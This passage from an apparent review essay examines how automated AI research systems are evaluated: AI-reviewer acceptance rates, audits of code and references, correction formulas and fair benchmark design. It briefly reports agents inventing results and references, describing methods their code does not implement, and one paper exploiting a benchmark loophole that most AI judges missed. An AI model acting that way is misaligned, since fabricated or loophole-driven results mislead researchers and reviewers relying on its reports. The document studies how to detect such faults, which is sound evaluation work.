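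Zhang and colleagues conclude that none of the 117 papers met the standard of a top conference. The best paper averaged 6.0, while the reviewers' guidelines required 8 for acceptance. When Codex repeated the GPU topics on much faster hardware, its average score fell from 4.50 to 4.26, so more computing power didn't help. But the researchers didn't put any human-written papers through the same inspection, so we don't know how many published papers would have passed.

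### Honest reporting and weak research

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave a stronger model much more time and money. The agents worked on the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS 2026 but were not yet public, so they couldn't find the answers online. One question was whether people can separate and control a language model's personality traits by changing its weights, the numbers it learns in training. The other was how to build an alarm that goes off when a model for tabular data becomes less accurate on new data.

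Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent program. It had six days, $3,000 of model use and separate credits for GPUs. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission. They gave the paper on personality traits 2 out of 6 and the paper on the alarm 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

Kirgis and colleagues read the logs and code and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results. The agents dropped attractive claims when the data contradicted them, and they supplied code to reproduce every result. They also ran hundreds of experiments and fixed crashing machines without help.

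The agents chose poor experiments and drew poor conclusions from them. The agent working on the alarm ruled out six approaches within 14 hours, using small tests or artificial changes to the data. It then wrote a paper arguing that the kind of alarm it had been looking for could not exist. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts. The conclusion of such a paper can be unsound even if all its numbers are correct.

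Automated reviewers gave the agents conflicting advice. The agents' own review component rejected every draft over about fifteen rounds of revision. The agents responded mostly by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and they finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent. The Stanford reviewer recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited this in their final reports. The experts gave the final versions a 1 or 2 out of 6. The comparison isn't exact because the experts and the Stanford reviewer read different versions, but the gap between their judgments is very wide.

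Two papers are a small sample, and the experts knew that AI had written them. The experts had also spent months on their own answers to the same questions, which may have made them less open to a different approach. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of their team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself out of control. They repeated the alarm project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex and saw most of the same problems, although this agent found a real dataset to test on. Stronger models have come out since the study appeared in August 2026.

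### ScientistTwo's gains and audits

ScientistTwo is the best evidence that an automated research system can combine high acceptance with sound work. Nam and colleagues also used Claude Opus 4.8 for the coding and spent an average of $3,765 per paper, close to the budget that Kirgis and colleagues allowed. The tasks were very different, though. ScientistTwo had a published method to beat, with working code and established benchmarks, while the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study had to decide what would count as an answer.

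ScientistTwo beat the published method on 86 of 107 problems. On those 86, the average gain was 25.2% and the median was 7.7%, so a few very large gains account for much of the average. These gains are valuable evidence because a benchmark result doesn't depend on whether a reviewer likes the paper. The system also has some protection against attributing a gain to the wrong cause. On one problem, its new method beat the published one on five of six measures, but the system rejected the new method because further tests showed that the gains came mainly from general changes in training.

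The size of the gains is less certain. ScientistTwo could test up to eight ideas on a problem and kept the best one. If it chose that idea using the same test results it later reported, some of the gain is luck. Nam and colleagues also had a language model take the gains from the papers' own main tables.

They then audited 49 of the papers, all on problems from ICML 2026, with a procedure that Meng and colleagues developed in the same group at Google. The table shows the results with and without the components that ScientistTwo uses to correct its own papers.

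| What the audit checks | How | Without corrections | With corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported scores | Runs the code again and compares the results | 50 of 50 papers passed | 49 of 49 passed |
| Task rules | Language models look for cheating, such as fixed answers in the code | 49 of 50 passed | 49 of 49 passed |
| References | Looks up each reference in academic databases | 19 of 1,840 invented | 0 of 1,814 invented |
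| Method | Language models compare the method section with the code | 39 of 50 passed | 49 of 49 passed |

The total falls to 49 because the system discards the one project that broke the rules.

The check on reported scores is the most convincing because it involves running the code and every paper passed without corrections. It rules out the kind of invented results that Zhang and colleagues found in Kimi Code's work, at least for these 49 papers.

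A reviewer that sees only the manuscript can miss a false description of the method. The check on methods found that, before the last correction, 11 of the 49 papers described a method that differed from their code. ScholarPeer accepted all but three of the corrected papers. Because it never sees the code, the corrections plausibly made no difference to its decisions. If so, it would also have accepted at least eight papers with a false description of their method.

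The perfect results after correction are weaker evidence than they appear. ScientistTwo corrects its papers with checks much like those in the audit. One component compares the paper with the code, and another rewrites the method section to match it. Nobody outside the group has repeated the audit. Language models also make mistakes as auditors. When Meng and colleagues used the procedure on five earlier systems, a DeepScientist paper passed even though its code used the column-rearranging loophole, because only two of the five AI judges flagged it.

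*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) lists three things a scientist would ask an auditor to check: the code, whether the reported result follows from it, and the data the analysis starts from. The audits of ScientistTwo cover the first two but have no separate check of the data. The audits also can't establish that an experiment was a good test. If a researcher compares a new method with a badly tuned version of an old one, the code will give the same misleading result every time. *XScientist* (2026), which describes a system for keeping research records, similarly notes that records can match perfectly even if the measurement behind them isn't scientifically valid.

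None of the four checks concerns novelty or importance. ScientistTwo assesses the novelty of its ideas before testing them, but retrieves only two reference papers to do so. The nine human reviewers rated its papers equal to human-written ones overall, slightly preferred its experiments, and were almost evenly split on its methods, but they did not rate novelty or importance separately. They read papers on problems from NeurIPS, while the audits covered papers on problems from ICML, so no paper has both a reported audit and a human rating.

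### How far acceptance and soundness can separate

The share of accepted papers with serious faults can be very high, as it was in MLReplicate, but for most systems the published totals are consistent with a wide range of shares. In ResearchArena, Claude Code received favourable Stanford reviews for 16 of its 39 papers, and 12 of the 39 did not match their files. Anywhere from none to all of those 12 could be among the 16 favourably reviewed papers. Even when a developer reports a high acceptance rate and a low rate of fabrication, readers need paper-by-paper results to know how many accepted papers are free of fabrication.

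Reviewers also reject papers that pass every check of their evidence. In the audit by Meng and colleagues, 14 of ScientistOne's 15 papers passed every check that applied to them, but ScholarPeer accepted only six of the 15, so it rejected at least eight papers that had passed the audit. Some of these rejections may have been right. Across all five systems, ScholarPeer's most frequent complaints were missing comparisons with published methods and tests that used a stand-in for the full system. Both problems affect a paper's soundness, and the audit doesn't check for either.

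Codex's papers show the widest gap. The inspectors found that 37 of the 39 (95%) matched their files, but only five (13%) received favourable reviews from the Stanford tool. Many of the others had underpowered experiments, which is a good reason to reject them. But even if each fault that Zhang and colleagues counted was in a different paper, 29 papers would have had a fault and ten would have had none. At least five papers without these faults therefore received unfavourable reviews.

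A paper can also be correct but too minor to publish. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes a coding agent that chose its own questions and wrote five papers, with records that let others check the work. AI reviewers rated the papers favourable or borderline for a workshop but below the standard of a main conference, with low marks for novelty and generality. Conferences have limited space and can reasonably reject such work. A system that reports its experiments honestly may therefore have a low acceptance rate because it asks questions that few people need answered.

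## What would a fair comparison of systems need?

An acceptance rate is hard to interpret until we know how the same reviewer judges papers of known quality. Organisers can find out by anchoring, which means sending the reviewer human-written papers that a conference has already accepted or rejected. Zhang and colleagues provide an anchor of this kind for the Stanford reviewer, which judged 76% of accepted ICLR papers and 52% of rejected ones favourably.

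### Correcting for the reviewer's mistakes

Suppose a share g of a system's papers are good and the rest are poor. The reviewer accepts a share s of the good papers and a share f of the poor ones, so the observed acceptance rate is

a = g × s + (1 − g) × f

Solving for g gives the estimated share of good papers:

g = (a − f) / (s − f)

Epidemiologists use this formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. In *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) give an example in which 5.3% of a group tested positive for HIV and the corrected estimate was 2.4%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies the same correction to AI judges.

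For the Stanford reviewer, s is 76% and f is 52%, if "good" means accepted by ICLR. An acceptance rate of 52% would then mean that none of the papers are good, and 76% would mean that all of them are. ICLR accepts about 32% of its submissions, so a typical batch would have a rate of 59.7%, which the formula turns back into 32%. The AI-written papers give stranger answers:

| Papers | Favourable reviews | Estimated share of good papers |
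|---|---|---|
| Typical ICLR 2025 submissions | 59.7% | 32% |
| Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | 41.0% | −46% |
| FARS | 21.6% | −127% |
| Codex (GPT-5.4) | 12.8% | −163% |
| Kimi Code (K2.5) | 5.1% | −195% |

A negative share is impossible. Chance could explain the result for Claude Code, because even if the underlying rates were equal, a gap as wide as the one between its 41% and the 52% for rejected human papers would appear about a quarter of the time. For the other three systems, chance would produce a gap as wide as theirs less than once in 10,000 times.

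One explanation for those three is that their papers are weaker than the ones ICLR rejected. Many rejected ICLR papers were written by experienced researchers and narrowly missed acceptance, so a 52% acceptance rate may be far too much to expect of a small pilot study. The other explanation is that the reviewer treats AI-written papers differently from human-written papers of the same quality, perhaps because of how they present their results.

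Experts could help to determine whether the reviewer treats AI-written papers differently or those papers are weaker. They would grade a mixed set of AI-written and rejected human papers without knowing which is which. Similar grades for both groups would mean that the reviewer treats the AI-written papers differently, while lower grades for the AI-written papers would mean that they are weaker.

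An estimate between 0 and 100% can be wrong for the same reasons, but readers couldn't tell from the number alone. Kim and colleagues used the formula to estimate how often two reviewers make the same criticism. They measured their AI judge's error rates on AI reviews and assumed that the same rates held for human reviews. They call this assumption plausible but untested.

### The cost of a weak reviewer

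The correction also magnifies sampling error. Dividing by s − f, which is 0.24 here, makes any error in the observed rate about four times as large. If a system had 60 of 100 papers accepted, the formula would give an estimate of 33% good papers, plus or minus 40 percentage points. The margin rises to about 50 points once we account for the sampling error in s and f, which come from only 100 papers each.

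A fair comparison should test the reviewer on rejected human papers as well as accepted ones. Nam and colleagues reported that the Stanford reviewer accepted 76% of ScientistTwo's papers on NeurIPS problems and 76% of the human papers behind those problems, but they didn't test any rejected papers. If the reviewer accepts only 10% of poor papers, the equal rates are good evidence that at least two-thirds of ScientistTwo's papers are good. If it accepts 52% of poor papers, as it did for ICLR, the share of good papers could be as low as 17%.

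Another risk in comparing two systems is that the reviewer may be better at judging one system's papers than the other's. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows this with AI judges that graded two small language models' answers to exam questions. On biology questions, one judge's gap between s and f was 38 points for one model's answers and only 9 points for the other's. Applying the error rates measured on one model's answers to both models produced a confident estimate that the worse model was better. Fiedler recommends checking the gap separately for each system, so experts have to grade some of each system's papers.

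Once those grades exist, there is a safer way to use them. Fiedler found that a method called PPI++ held up much better in simulations when the judge was weak. It starts from the experts' own estimate and adjusts it:

estimate = e + λ × (a₂ − a₁)

Here e is the share of papers in the expert-graded sample that the experts judged good, a₁ is the AI reviewer's acceptance rate on that sample, and a₂ is its rate on the remaining papers. The weight λ is close to zero when the AI reviewer is a poor guide to the experts' grades, so a poor reviewer can't move the estimate far from e. Suppose the experts judge 20% of 30 papers to be good, while the AI reviewer accepts 40% of those 30 and 50% of the other 70. With λ at 0.2, the estimate is 22%.

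### A crossed design

In a crossed design, every system works on every topic and every reviewer reads every paper. A hard topic or a harsh reviewer then lowers all the systems' scores and leaves the differences between them unchanged. The table lists what else a fair comparison needs and the problem each requirement addresses.

| Requirement | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|
| The same brief, budget and human help for every system | Agent Laboratory had far more detailed instructions than its rivals in MLReplicate |
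| Every system on every topic | Acceptance rates differ between research areas |
| Several runs of each system on each topic | One lucky run can look like a special strength |
| Several reviewer models that no developer used | ScientistTwo did better with the reviewer it had revised for |
| Accepted and rejected human papers in the same batch | Nobody can tell how lenient an unanchored reviewer is |
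| An acceptance bar fixed before the papers arrive | FARS beat Codex at one bar and lost at another |
| Every attempt counted | Crashed runs and short papers disappeared from MLReplicate's 27% |

Equal inputs are the hardest requirement to meet, because the systems take input in different formats. Gaddipati and colleagues wrote that every system in MLReplicate received "identical semantic content", but the inputs ranged from two sentences to notes on every stage of the project. An organiser could instead write one brief per topic and convert it to each system's format without adding anything. If a system couldn't work from the brief, that would count as a failure on that topic.

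The organiser also has to decide whether the systems should share a language model. Comparing systems on the same model shows which is best designed. Meng and colleagues did this with five systems, all using Gemini 3.1 Pro. Someone choosing a system may care more about how each performs with the model its developers recommend. Either comparison is fair if the organiser states which one was made.

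Counting every attempt can change an acceptance rate substantially. The Stanford reviewer accepted 72% of ScientistTwo's papers, but those 62 acceptances amount to only 58% of the 107 problems the system attempted.

Crossed designs are practical, and at least one benchmark from late 2026 uses one. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested 20 models on eight AI research tasks, with six runs of each model on each task. Each model decided which experiments to run, and the same coding agent carried them out for all the models and for 24 human experts. Jaffe and Sherburn calculated uncertainty by repeatedly drawing a random set of tasks and then a random set of runs within each task, so the intervals reflect both the small number of tasks and the random variation between runs.

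Two models refused one of the tasks. Jaffe and Sherburn left those results out instead of scoring them as failures, and found that dropping the task for every model made little difference. Leaving out refusals is reasonable in a test of research judgment, but a benchmark that measures how often a system delivers a paper should count them as failures, because the user gets no paper.

### How many papers, and at what price?

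MLReplicate's eight topics were too few to separate most of its systems. If two systems have true acceptance rates p₁ and p₂, the number of independent papers needed from each is roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 7.85 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. For rates of 30% and 50%, the calculation is

7.85 × (0.21 + 0.25) / 0.04 ≈ 90

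Distinguishing an acceptance rate of 30% from one of 50% would take about 90 papers per system, and distinguishing 30% from 40% would take about 350. Testing more systems also raises the number, because each added comparison is another chance to find a difference that isn't real. Six systems make 15 pairs, and a strict correction for 15 comparisons raises the 90 to about 165.

Thirty topics with three runs each would give 90 papers. Runs on the same topic are not fully independent, but in ResearchArena the topics seemed to affect all the agents about equally. Such shared effects cancel out when every system runs on every topic. The benchmark would need more topics if systems differed greatly in which topics suited them.

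Published prices per paper suggest what 90 papers would cost:

| System | Price per paper | 90 papers |
|---|---|---|
| CycleResearcher | $0.46 | $41 |
| Coding agents in ResearchArena | about $9 | about $810 |
| AI Researcher | $17.72 | $1,595 |
| FARS | about $1,040 | about $94,000 |
| ScientistTwo | $3,765 | about $339,000 |

These figures all come from 2026 publications, though CycleResearcher and AI Researcher ran on older models. Cost does not justify a small benchmark for the three cheapest entries, but few universities could pay for 90 ScientistTwo papers, let alone for several systems of that kind.

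Three expert reviews of each paper would mean 270 reviews per system, so it may be more realistic for experts to grade a random sample of the papers.

Comparing systems by their full scores instead of accept or reject decisions can require far fewer papers. In ResearchArena, Claude Code averaged 0.52 points more than Codex. If that is the true gap, detecting it from the scores would take about 33 papers from each agent. Detecting the difference in their acceptance rates at an acceptance threshold of 6 (21% and 10%) would take about 190 from each.

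A weak reviewer increases the number of papers needed. The figure of 90 papers is for detecting a difference in the reviewer's acceptance rates, not in the share of papers that are good. If 30% of one system's papers and 50% of another's were good, and the Stanford reviewer were the only judge, it would accept 59% and 64% of them, and telling the systems apart would take about 1,600 papers each. With a reviewer that accepted 85% of good papers and 15% of poor ones, it would take only about 190 per system. Improving the reviewer may therefore help more than generating more papers.

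### Other ways to measure research ability

A better design makes an acceptance rate more reliable, but the reviewer still judges a paper and not the work behind it. Other measures test different parts of research:

| Measure | What it tests | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | The whole paper, as the reviewer sees it | Whether the experiments took place |
| Blind comparison with human papers | Which paper experts prefer | Faults in the code and data |
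| Replication of known results | Ability to carry out a study | Choice of question, originality |
| Artifact checks | Whether the paper matches its code and logs | Importance, quality of the experimental design |
| Results that anyone can verify | Whether the result is correct | Why it matters, how well the paper explains it |

**Paired comparison.** When experts compare two papers on the same problem, nobody has to set an acceptance bar, and an expert's harshness affects both papers. The nine reviewers of ScientistTwo's papers gave them an average overall score of 3.7 out of 5, which is hard to interpret alone. In a direct comparison, which is clearer, they rated the papers as equal to accepted human papers. But such comparisons are hard to keep blind, because ScientistTwo's paper presents a method that beats the one in the human paper, so an attentive reader could work out which came first.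 Small preferences also take many pairs to detect, about 195 if experts prefer one side 60% of the time.

PaperBench, one of the replication benchmarks that Zhang and colleagues list, tests whether agents can replicate 20 ICML 2024 papers from scratch and grades them against detailed rubrics. The target is known, so a polished paper can't make up for a failed experiment. However, a system could do very well without producing an original idea, and the published answer may have been in its training data.

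Artifact checks work best as a condition for counting a paper at all, because a trivial or badly designed study can still pass them.

A fair comparison needs verifiable results. TasteVal scores each solution on hidden test data, so the score doesn't depend on a reviewer's opinion or a written paper. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, reached the level of the best human attempts with less than half the computing time, a 2.3-fold advantage (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), and at about one-thirtieth of the experts' average cost per run. This is direct evidence of skill at choosing and interpreting experiments, which an acceptance count can't isolate. But Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks with quick feedback and easy verification, which research often lacks.

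Even results like these depend on how the benchmark defines success. The best models' advantage has doubled about every three months since December 2025 when measured by the computing time needed to match a given score. When the same runs are measured by the models' final scores relative to the experts', the advantage has doubled only about every 15 months, with no sign of acceleration.

Mathematics offers the strictest form of verification. A proof assistant such as Lean checks each step of a formal proof by computer, and in 2026 AI systems produced machine-checked proofs that settled open problems. A reviewer's opinion of the writing doesn't affect whether a proof is correct. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches what the mathematicians meant, and decide whether the result is important.

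Much research work never becomes a paper. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) tracks how the company's researchers use coding agents. In October, the agents completed without human help an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%.

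Those rates also have a selection problem, because they depend on which tasks the researchers hand over. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. A workload with four monitoring tasks for every serving task would have a success rate of 68%, while the reverse mix would have 36%. The figures are also the company's own estimates, and other developers can't repeat them on the same tasks. They are still good evidence that agents do useful research that acceptance rates would not measure.

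### Why keep acceptance rates?

Even with these alternatives, developers have good reasons to keep reporting acceptance rates. An automated review is quick enough to run on every paper, while expert comparisons and code inspections take much longer. A reviewer also considers the question, the earlier literature, the method, the results and the explanation together, and most other measures leave out at least one of these. TasteVal, for example, gives the model its research problem, so a system that always chose pointless questions could still score well.

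Acceptance is also easier for most people to understand than a measure such as a 2.3-fold compute multiplier, because they have some idea of what it means for a conference to accept a paper. That familiarity can mislead them when only software has judged the paper, so reports of the rate need to say what was accepted and by whom.

A report of an acceptance rate should state:

- the system's version, its language models, and the cost and date of the runs
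- the instructions and human help it received
- how many projects it attempted, finished and submitted, and who chose the submissions
- the reviewer's model, version and prompt, and whether anyone used it to develop the system or revise the papers
- the acceptance bar, when the organisers set it, and the score of every paper
- how many accepted and rejected human papers pass the same reviewer
- a confidence interval that allows for repeated runs on the same topic
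- which of the accepted papers passed a check of their code, data and references
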